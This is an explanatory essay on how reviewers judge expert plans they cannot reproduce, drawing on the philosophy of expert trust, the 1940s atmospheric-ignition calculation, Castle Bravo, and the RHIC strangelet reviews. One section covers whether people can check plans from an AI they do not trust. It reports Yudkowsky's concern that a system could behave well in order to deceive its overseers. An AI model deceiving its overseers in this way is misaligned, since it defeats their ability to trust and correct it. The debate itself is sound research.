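# How institutions have reviewed expert plans that the reviewers could not reproduce

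## Judging a plan one could not have written

Governments, courts and scientific laboratories regularly have to approve or refuse plans that their decision makers could not have drawn up. Officials who review proposals for dams, reactors, new drugs and particle accelerators know less about them than the applicants do. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), a guide from Australia's parliamentary library, describes policy makers as increasingly reliant on experts for decisions that carry significant public risk.

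Suppose the head of a state dam-safety office has ninety days to decide whether a company may fill the reservoir behind a new dam. She trained as a lawyer, and nobody on her staff has designed a dam of this height. The application relies on a computer model of the rock under the dam. The company's engineers spent four years building the model from drill samples. If she approves the application and the rock gives way, a town downstream will flood, but refusing could needlessly leave the valley without the water.

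Here the company is the proposer and the official is the reviewer. Reproducing a plan means arriving at it, or at the analysis behind it, independently and from scratch. For the dam, that would require new drilling and a new model. Checking a plan means testing the finished version, which a reviewer may be able to do without being able to produce one. Most real reviewers can redo part of the work but not all of it. Review time is the calendar time from submission to decision, and review effort is the hours of work spent on the review.

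A missed flaw is a serious fault in a plan that passes review, and a wrongful rejection is the refusal of a sound plan. An official who refuses every dam plan she does not fully understand will miss very few flaws, but she will also approve very few plans and reject some sound ones. Wrongful rejections are harder to count than missed flaws because a dam that was never built leaves little trace, while everyone can see a flooded town.

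### Why checking can be easier, and where it stops being easier

Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 could try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. A reviewer who is given the answer, 83 and 97, can check it with a single multiplication. That check works whether the proposer ran through the primes, noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or guessed, and it doesn't depend on the proposer's honesty.

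The gap becomes enormous with larger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Confirming the factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei writes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. That quick check covers only what a visitor can see, so it would not reveal whether the site leaks passwords.

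"This plan has no serious flaw" is one of the harder kinds of claim to check. A reviewer told only that 8,053 is prime must try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89 before agreeing. Mathematicians have devised certificates for prime numbers, which are extra information that lets a simple procedure confirm the result. Nobody has devised one for the rock under a dam, and the claim that the dam is safe covers every crack, every possible flood and every mistake in the model.

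The opposite claim is much easier to check. If a geologist tells the official that a seam of clay runs under the left bank, she can have the spot drilled. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, builds on this in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He observes that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but can judge far more easily whether a possible bug pointed out by a second AI system is real. This replaces one impossible question with many manageable ones. But it depends on how thorough the second system is, because confirming forty bugs does not establish that there are no others.

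Checking something can even be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. In practice, a reviewer can send back any program that does not clearly stop and ask for a simpler one. Officials can do the same with plans. They will wrongly reject some sound plans that have no simple version, and the method gives less protection against a proposer who wants to deceive, because the proposer can hide a flaw in one place while the reviewer has to search everywhere.

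### Relying on experts

The official could ask about the engineers instead of the rock. The philosopher John Hardwig analysed that step in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He describes a case in which person A has good reasons to believe a claim, and person B has good reasons to think that A has them. B has not done the research, may lack the training or talent to do it, cannot judge A's evidence and perhaps cannot even understand it. Hardwig holds that B's belief can still be rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and they would become more so as the society learned more.

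B's reasons, though, concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. The evidence that the dam will hold is no stronger after the official has read the engineers' résumés.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson may raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether they are good, so she may have to drop one that still looks right to her. He allows exceptions where she has grounds to think that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Where the experts disagree, he grants that she has no method for choosing between them, so she must suspend belief or settle the matter on some admittedly non-rational basis. An official with ninety days cannot really suspend belief, because leaving the reservoir empty is also a decision.

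Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after roughly another 50 person-years had gone into equipment. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article came about, and none of them could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require. So often no single author understands the whole of a plan. Each understands a part and trusts colleagues for the rest, and a flaw can lie where two specialists' work meets and neither of them looked.

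The town downstream might then hire its own geologist, who testifies that the rock will slip. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem and asks whether someone who remains a novice can be justified in trusting one expert over the other. Scientists who assess each other start from their own opinions about the subject, but a novice has no such opinions, or none she has a right to rely on. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead.

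The novice can first consider the experts' own arguments. Most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But she can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If the company's engineer answers every point the geologist makes, and the geologist never answers the engineer's, that is some evidence that the engineer knows more. The evidence is weak, because a well-coached witness can give the same impression, and it may take expertise to tell a real answer from an evasion.

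She might count how many other experts take each side. Goldman's objection here is mathematical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer approves 90% of safe dams and 30% of unsafe ones. His approval then multiplies the odds that this dam is safe by 0.9/0.3, or 3. For a second engineer, Y, who agrees with the first, X, the further multiplier is

P(Y approves | X approves, dam safe) ÷ P(Y approves | X approves, dam unsafe).

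If Y has the same record and works independently, the multiplier for his approval is also 3, and the two approvals together raise the odds ninefold. If Y goes along with X 80% of the time, whatever the state of the rock, the multiplier is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and his approval adds no evidence. A hundred such followers would add none either. A partly independent Y still adds some evidence, as long as he is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Novices seldom have good evidence of whether he is.

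Goldman next considers credentials and ratings from third parties as evidence. These rest on agreement between the expert and whoever certified him, so they raise the same problem. Goldman also cites a critique of the mental health professions by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that credentials were plentiful but the expertise behind them was seriously in doubt.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay to study the drugs they expect to do well. In the dam case both sides have an interest, so checking for interests may not help an outsider choose between them. It also fails when a whole field shares a bias, because the outsider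 then has no expert without that bias for comparison.

Goldman thinks that past track records may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person today cannot tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who gets many such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack, and a novice can establish this without acquiring that knowledge. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for the people they train. But track records are not always available. A juror cannot collect the records of the witnesses in front of him, and for a new kind of dam there may be no earlier cases.

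Goldman offers all this partly as a reply to Hardwig, who had come to describe a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman argues that it need not be, though he concedes that the novice's position is often daunting. Both write about people who mostly listen, as a juror does. A licensing office can also demand documents, pay another team to check the plan, or let the reservoir rise ten metres and wait to see what happens.

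### When the proposer is an AI system

Much work on AI safety tries to establish that a system can be trusted, for instance that it has no hidden aims. But people might be able to use plans from a system they did not trust if they could test each plan on its merits, as they can test proposed factors of 8,051 by multiplying them.

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that human checking alone cannot make an AI's plan safe to use if the plan is powerful enough to save the world. He was writing about what he calls pivotal acts, actions drastic enough to save the world from other, unsafe AI systems. If people already knew how to carry out such an act, he reasoned, they could do it themselves. Since they do not, the AI's plan must draw on facts about the world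 that they lack. Without those facts, they cannot work out everything the plan would do, least of all when its effects pass through a world they only partly understand. An AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must, he argued, be much weaker than people in that field.

Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown the correct design would not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody then knew. They could still test the design by building it and feeling the air, but Yudkowsky is concerned with plans whose first trial could be fatal. He also does not expect to learn much from an AI's good behavior, since a system that understands its situation can behave well in order to deceive.

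Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022). He accepts that powerful AI could well disempower humanity, but calls the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He offers little support for this in the reply, and says there that he mostly states his disagreements without argument. He also rejects the idea that success depends on a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as progress in safety research or convincing demonstrations of the risk, and that they would probably carry out large projects by combining abilities learned on smaller tasks with quicker feedback. If so, reviewers would face many modest plans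 and could learn from the early ones.

Part of the dispute is about what checking has to achieve. Yudkowsky wants the checker to know all the consequences, which no dam inspector has ever known. Christiano compares the difficulty of checking with that of producing, but checking can be far easier than producing and still be too hard. The researcher John Wentworth made a similar point in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), arguing that most of the goods in his house have faults he did not know to look for when he bought them, and that delegated safety research would go wrong in the same way. Readers objected that noticing what is wrong with a chair is still easier than building a better one. Wentworth answered that, for AI, a single property that people cannot verify is enough to block delegation if survival depends on it.

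Neither side has settled the question. Two sorts of evidence bear on it: controlled tests of how many flaws reviewers find, and the history of institutions that had to decide anyway. Those institutions have used these methods:

- assuming the worst at every uncertain step and seeing whether the disaster still fails to follow
- looking for evidence of safety that does not depend on the proposer's own theory
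- questioning the proposer and recalculating selected results
- giving the problem to a second team
- playing the plan against an opponent
- auditing the evidence against a deadline
- having a computer check every step of a proof

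## Assuming the worst at every step: the atmospheric-ignition calculation

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough, the first fusions might heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the world. The physicists could not settle the question by testing a bomb, because if the reaction did spread, it would kill everyone.

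The physicists settled the question of atmospheric ignition on paper. The surviving version of their calculation is a bounding argument, which shows that the atmosphere would not ignite even under the worst assumption at every uncertain step. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but a bounding argument requires only an upper limit on that rate.

### What the physicists did before the test

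Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Berkeley group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. A weapons laboratory's history of the hydrogen bomb (Sandia, 1969) dates the visit to July 1942. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer thought further experiments were necessary.

Meanwhile Hans Bethe, soon to head the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, made his own estimate. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he remembered finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller was convinced very quickly, and that Oppenheimer was convinced when he returned. John Lestone, a present-day Los Alamos scientist quoted in Spivey's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2023), says Bethe came back after an hour and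 said "rubbish". Lestone was paraphrasing some eighty years after the event, but this first review was short in every account.

Bethe said in 1982 that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, also traces the alarm to Teller's very conservative assumptions. Because those assumptions were so pessimistic, a reviewer who stopped at Teller's first figures would have refused the test over a danger that did not exist.

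At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work Bethe considered much better than his own estimate. It is unclear how far that work had got by the time of the test. The report now available to outsiders dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier one in 1943, but it is hard to find more than references to it. The wartime reasoning was probably similar to that in the 1946 report. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". This contrast helped his case, since he was defending the safety of a still larger bomb.

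One outsider, the mathematician Richard Hamming, saw some of the numbers. He left for Los Alamos in April 1945 and recalled a man bringing him a calculation that the man described as the probability that the test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming checked it himself and reported the next day that the arithmetic was "apparently correct", as Ricochet quotes him. This was a real review of a small part of the argument, but it could not have caught a mistake in the physics.

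The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Hours beforehand, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, disliked this at first but later decided that it had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). James Conant, a chemist and one of the government's senior science administrators, saw a much longer flash than he had expected and instantly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

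### Inside LA-602

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, the 1946 report usually called LA-602. A fire spreads only while the burning part gains heat faster than it loses it. The authors therefore compared two rates at each temperature and called their ratio the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second.

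Wherever the factor is above 1, the burning dies out. The gain depends on how often nuclei fuse and how much energy each fusion gives:

energy gained ∝ density of nitrogen × cross section × speed of the nuclei × energy per reaction.

The cross section is the target area that one nucleus presents to another.

Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The calculation assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when the pair becomes a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. Burning a carbon atom, by comparison, releases about 4 electronvolts. A complete merger of the two nuclei would release more energy, but it happens rarely, and the energy leaves as gamma rays, which would not sustain the chain reaction.

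The authors had no measured cross section, so they used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). This assumes that any two nuclei that touch will react. Nuclei repel each other electrically, and at lower temperatures few get close enough to touch. The authors drew one curve that ignored this repulsion and another that allowed for it. The nearest measurements they had were for neutrons and helium nuclei striking nitrogen, where the cross section peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

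The main energy loss is radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The authors calculated the electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it. They accounted for the electrons staying cooler than the nuclei and therefore radiating less than they would at the same temperature, which reduces the calculated safety margin. They left out several effects that might have reduced the danger further, because those effects were uncertain.

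A large enough fireball might trap its own radiation, which would seem to remove the main way it loses energy. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* argues that filling the space with radiation at the fireball's temperature would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the reactions produce.

At lower temperatures, the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains falls as the air gets hotter, which the paper calls the only disquieting feature of its result. It reaches 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 100 billion degrees. That margin seems thin when the whole planet is at stake, but it remains after the calculation has exaggerated the danger at every step. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so the ratio would be 3.2 if only half of the touching pairs reacted.

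The bomb would also have to heat enough air. A helium nucleus from the reaction travels about 57 metres before it stops, so a smaller hot region would lose the particles needed to keep it hot. A sphere of that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each carries 15 MeV on average, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV. The complete fission of a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. More than a million kilograms would therefore have to fission, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms. This assumes that all the energy goes into the nuclei of the air, but the authors expected at most about 1% of it to do so.

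*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* also considers far larger bombs, with volumes above 1,000 cubic metres. That figure comes from its abstract, as printed in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In such a large hot region, X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy. This would stop the reaction within a distance that is short compared with the depth of the atmosphere. Steam from a heated ocean would add hydrogen to the air, but the reactions of hydrogen with nitrogen looked no more dangerous.

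Even so, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" did not claim certainty. It allowed that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and it warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

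A reader with no nuclear physics can tell whether each of these assumptions overstates or understates the danger, since doubling a loss or halving a gain makes ignition less likely. She can also redo the division that gives a million kilograms. But she cannot tell whether 2 barns is really an upper limit. It is one for two nitrogen nuclei at these energies, although a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs slow neutrons as though it were hundreds of times its actual size. She also cannot tell whether the calculation includes every reaction that matters.

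### Later checks

In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a specialist in high-pressure physics who would win a Nobel Prize later that year, objected to an underwater explosion planned for an upcoming series of US tests because he feared it might start fusion in the water. He admitted that he did not know nuclear physics, but he argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what may happen in new territory. He therefore thought the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe was "exceedingly weak". He worried most that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the safety case had been flimsy. His message reached Groves, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything. LA-602 followed five months later and may have been a response to it.

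The experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted came about a decade after their conversation, after several bombs had already exploded. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that, for security reasons, nobody directly told Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters why the measurements were wanted, so they had less reason to lean towards a welcome answer. The measured cross section was smaller than the geometric one. Air around a bomb also reaches only a few million degrees, far too cool for nitrogen nuclei to overcome their repulsion at any significant rate.

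In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear with a warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and asked for someone to rerun the calculation on a modern computer. According to Time, Bethe had told the Senate's atomic energy committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Now he said that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

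In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory published the kind of study that Dudley had asked for. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion under any circumstances. They also calculated that an ocean with about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real one could burn, but only if something ignited it with the energy of 20 million megatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons.

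Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so he was another reviewer from the proposers' circle. But the study appeared in *Physical Review A*, an open journal, thirty-seven years after Teller asked his question, and any physicist could examine it there.

### The "three in a million" story

In the best-known version of the story, Compton allowed the test because the chance of catastrophe came out slightly below a limit he had set in advance. The source is a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with him. Later writers disagree on the number by up to a factor of ninety. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) gives three in a million, while Horgan gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which names its measure of the risk of losing control of advanced AI after Compton, gives three in 100,000 and calls the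 story apocryphal.

Kent, a physicist, could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. He found LA-602 convincing, but it contains no probability and no results from which to derive one. In April 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He thought the analysis did not support any meaningful statement about probabilities, because a bomb could not plausibly create the conditions for ignition.

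It is less certain that Compton said it at all. Kent infers that he did, since Compton apparently never corrected an article that showed him gambling with humanity's future. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus adds that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations, so even if he made the remark, it would be poor evidence of what they contained.

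However, others close to the work also talked in odds. Hamming's visitor called his result a probability. Teller, in a recollection published by Web of Stories, said that later studies improved on "our assurance of one in a million". Teller's phrase seems to be a loose expression of confidence. Hamming's story leaves open whether someone tried to compute a figure, but none has turned up, and the surviving argument does not depend on one.

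### Who could check what

Bethe and Konopinski could do the physics themselves, and Bethe checked Teller's estimate by redoing it from scratch. But they were Teller's colleagues on a secret project that they all wanted to succeed. Teller raised the alarm, assigned Konopinski to the problem and co-wrote the report that dismissed the danger, while promoting a much more powerful bomb of his own.

Ord points out that because of wartime secrecy, the calculation had less external review than a typical academic paper. He also thinks the scientists were vulnerable to motivated thinking, since the bomb would be so useful to their country. He suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group to analyse the problem independently. But the physicists would have died along with everyone else if the atmosphere had ignited, which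 gave them a strong reason to get the answer right.

Groves, an army engineer, could not have repeated any of the work. Compton was a Nobel laureate and an expert on how X-rays scatter, but if Bethe was right, he was also relying on colleagues' word. Both were in the position Hardwig describes, with good reasons to trust certain people but no evidence of their own about nitrogen.

In 1942 Compton approved the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built in the middle of Chicago, although he knew that a runaway reaction there would be a disaster. He did not tell Robert Maynard Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago. Hutchins was a legal scholar, and according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Compton reasoned that he should not ask a lawyer to judge nuclear physics. He later explained that Hutchins would have had to refuse for the sake of the university's welfare.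 The reactor ran safely, so a refusal might have been a wrongful rejection, but Compton avoided it by excluding the reviewer, and the people of Chicago had no say.

In Germany a political leader, Hitler's armaments minister Albert Speer, did ask whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty. He later wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Hitler did not like the thought of the earth turning into "a glowing star". According to Nautilus, though, the German bomb project faltered because its scientists doubted that they could finish in time to affect the war.

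### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, Los Alamos badly misjudged a different thermonuclear reaction. The Castle Bravo test, on March 1, 1954, exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb released 15. Brookings puts the prediction at 5 to 6. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

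The lithium in the fuel was about 40% lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. The designers counted on the lithium-6 and expected the lithium-7 to be essentially inert. But, as Nuclear Weapon Archive explains, fast neutrons from the explosion broke lithium-7 into helium and tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. A later test in the same series, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, three times the predicted amount. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) attributes the higher yield to the same mistaken assumptions.

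Ord uses Castle Bravo to question the earlier calculation. By 1954 the scientists knew more about thermonuclear reactions and had spent much longer on the problem, but they still miscalculated the bomb's yield. He argues that the chance of a major error should be below 1% when the whole world is in danger, and he doubts that the wartime check met that standard.

The comparison is slightly unfair to LA-602, because the Bravo designers wanted a best estimate of the yield, not an upper limit. They estimated that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. Under LA-602's rule, they would have had to assume that it reacted as readily as the size of its nucleus allowed and released as much energy as it could. Their limit would then probably have been high enough to include the actual yield of fifteen megatons.

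Yet LA-602 also contains judgments of the kind that failed at Bikini, where the designers of Castle Bravo learned about lithium-7 from the explosion. The paper exaggerates the nitrogen reaction but sets other reactions aside as too rare or too weak to matter, some of them in a sentence or two. Assuming the worst protects against a wrong number for a process the paper analyzes, but not against a process it overlooks or wrongly dismisses. The risk at Trinity therefore lay less in the narrow ratio of 1.6 than in the chance that the argument was mistaken. Years after the decision, the Oak Ridge measurements and Weaver and Wood's analysis greatly reduced that chance for nitrogen.

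## Safety arguments that rest on separate evidence: particle colliders

LA-602 relied on nuclear physics throughout, so a reader who doubted the physics had little other evidence to consider. In 1999 four physicists had to judge a danger that nobody could calculate properly. They looked for evidence outside their own theory and found some in the Moon's continued existence.

In July 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. That month *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that the machine might create black holes. As the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case*, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the black hole scenario was not credible, but that RHIC might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new form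 of matter. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster implausible, but the press took up the question, and by the end of the month Brookhaven's director had asked for a safety report.

He gave the job to Wilczek and three other physicists, who finished in about two months. One of them, Robert Jaffe, had helped develop the theory of strange matter. The four could redo almost any calculation in the field, but no one could work out from the accepted theory of quarks whether stable strangelets exist.

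### What theory could rule out

Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, and a strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, a third and heavier kind. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, pick up electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how this might continue until the whole Earth had become a lump about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would collect a cloud of electrons and remain in the collider wall like an unusual atom.

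Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the Brookhaven report, list four conditions for a disaster:

- strange matter is stable in bulk
- small lumps of it last long enough to do harm
- its most stable form has a negative charge
- a collision can make such a lump

Theory counts against all four. For example, surface effects tend to break up small lumps, and strange quarks are heavier and therefore scarcer, which leaves the lump positively charged. Collisions are also far too hot to be a likely source of strangelets. A deliberately high estimate gave one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions, and RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. But the authors admitted that models of strange matter were too rough to show whether it was stable.

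The Brookhaven reviewers were more confident about black holes. They found that even if all the energy of a collision were squeezed into the smallest possible space, gravity would be about 10²² times too weak to form one. They thought no accelerator in the foreseeable future would come close. Two years later, the physicist Steven Giddings suggested that the next collider at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, might make a black hole every second if space had hidden extra dimensions. The Brookhaven estimate took for granted that space has only three dimensions, so its large safety margin did not cover this possibility.

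### The Moon as an experiment

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them are iron nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that energetic iron nuclei strike iron on the Moon about 6 × 10¹⁰ times per second, or about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. If any of these collisions had left a dangerous strangelet at rest in the soil, the Moon would now be strange matter.

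If a collision on the Moon is treated as equivalent to one at RHIC, the chance of disaster per collision cannot be much more than 1 in 10²⁸, which gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. However, RHIC used gold, a much heavier metal, at much higher energy.

The speed of the debris also differs. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a new particle can end up almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, most of the debris flies onward. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei in the soil before it could stop and grow. The paper assumes that a few would emerge slowly from the struck nucleus, and it tries four estimates of how few. Relative to RHIC, the results range from no loss to a loss of about 300,000-fold, and the paper rounds the worst case up to a million.

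| Collisions counted as comparable | Number on the Moon | After the allowance for break-up | Limit on the chance of disaster in RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at the older energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

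"Gold" here covers all the heaviest nuclei in cosmic rays. The bottom row most closely matches RHIC, but its limit of 1 rules nothing out. The authors preferred the top row because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies, and because they thought iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold. The most reassuring figure therefore depended on the theory that the evidence from the Moon was supposed to back up.

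Cosmic rays gave much stronger evidence against another fear, that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state. Such a change would spread in every direction at the speed of light, so the speed of the debris would not matter. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened close enough for their effects to have reached us. That limits the risk from RHIC to about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶ after allowing for the rarity of gold.

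### Ways round the evidence

Dar and two colleagues, all at CERN, looked for the worst case. They assumed that strangelets form only in collisions between very heavy nuclei, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Any made on the Moon would then hit the soil at nearly the speed of light and break up, while those made at RHIC could survive. They considered this contrary to all expectation, but if it were true, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

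They turned instead to collisions in space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on as they would in a collider. A slow strangelet made there would drift until a new star swept it up, and it would then destroy the star in something like a supernova. Let p be the chance that one collision makes such a strangelet. Over ten billion years, by their estimate, the average star would pick up 10¹⁶ × p of them. In a galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, the number of stars destroyed per year would be

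2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ × p ÷ 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p.

Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. According to the paper, an extra 2.5 of a completely new type could not have gone unnoticed, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. For RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸.

This argument also has a gap, which Jaffe and colleagues credit to correspondence with the letter writer Wagner and the physicist Adrian Kent. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before a star could form. One made in a laboratory would then have time to stop and start growing, while one made in space would decay harmlessly. The Moon argument does not have this weakness, but neither limit would rule out a strangelet that was both short-lived and made only at rest. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory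 limit.

Kent (2000), playing devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found more gaps. The Moon limits fail at any speed if only collisions between gold nuclei make dangerous strangelets. In space, strangelets mostly meet hydrogen, which might make them harmless, while the heavier nuclei on Earth might not. The supernova limit also assumes that strangelets survive collisions at up to a tenth of the speed of light. The limit depends on the cube of that speed, so halving the speed makes the limit eight times weaker.

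Kent also argued that every limit on the risk rests partly on theory, which is needed to connect observations of the Moon or a star with the collider. Anyone who claims that a risk is below one in a million must be at least that sure of each assumption. Physicists normally ignore ideas that have a 1% chance of being right, and research would be very slow if they didn't, but a 1% chance of error is alarmingly high in a safety argument.

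### Whether the limits were small enough

In a later paper Kent set aside the gaps and took the limits at face value. He multiplied the supernova limit by the world's population:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths.

This figure is an expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, and only an upper limit, since the true risk may be zero. But Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. The limit of 10⁻⁵ derived from the Moon would allow up to 60,000 expected deaths.

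The first version of the Brookhaven report described risk limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues declared it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but that is how long RHIC would take, on average, to produce one dangerous strangelet if the risk were as high as their evidence allowed.

Kent later guessed how the Brookhaven authors went wrong. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a 1-in-10,000 chance.

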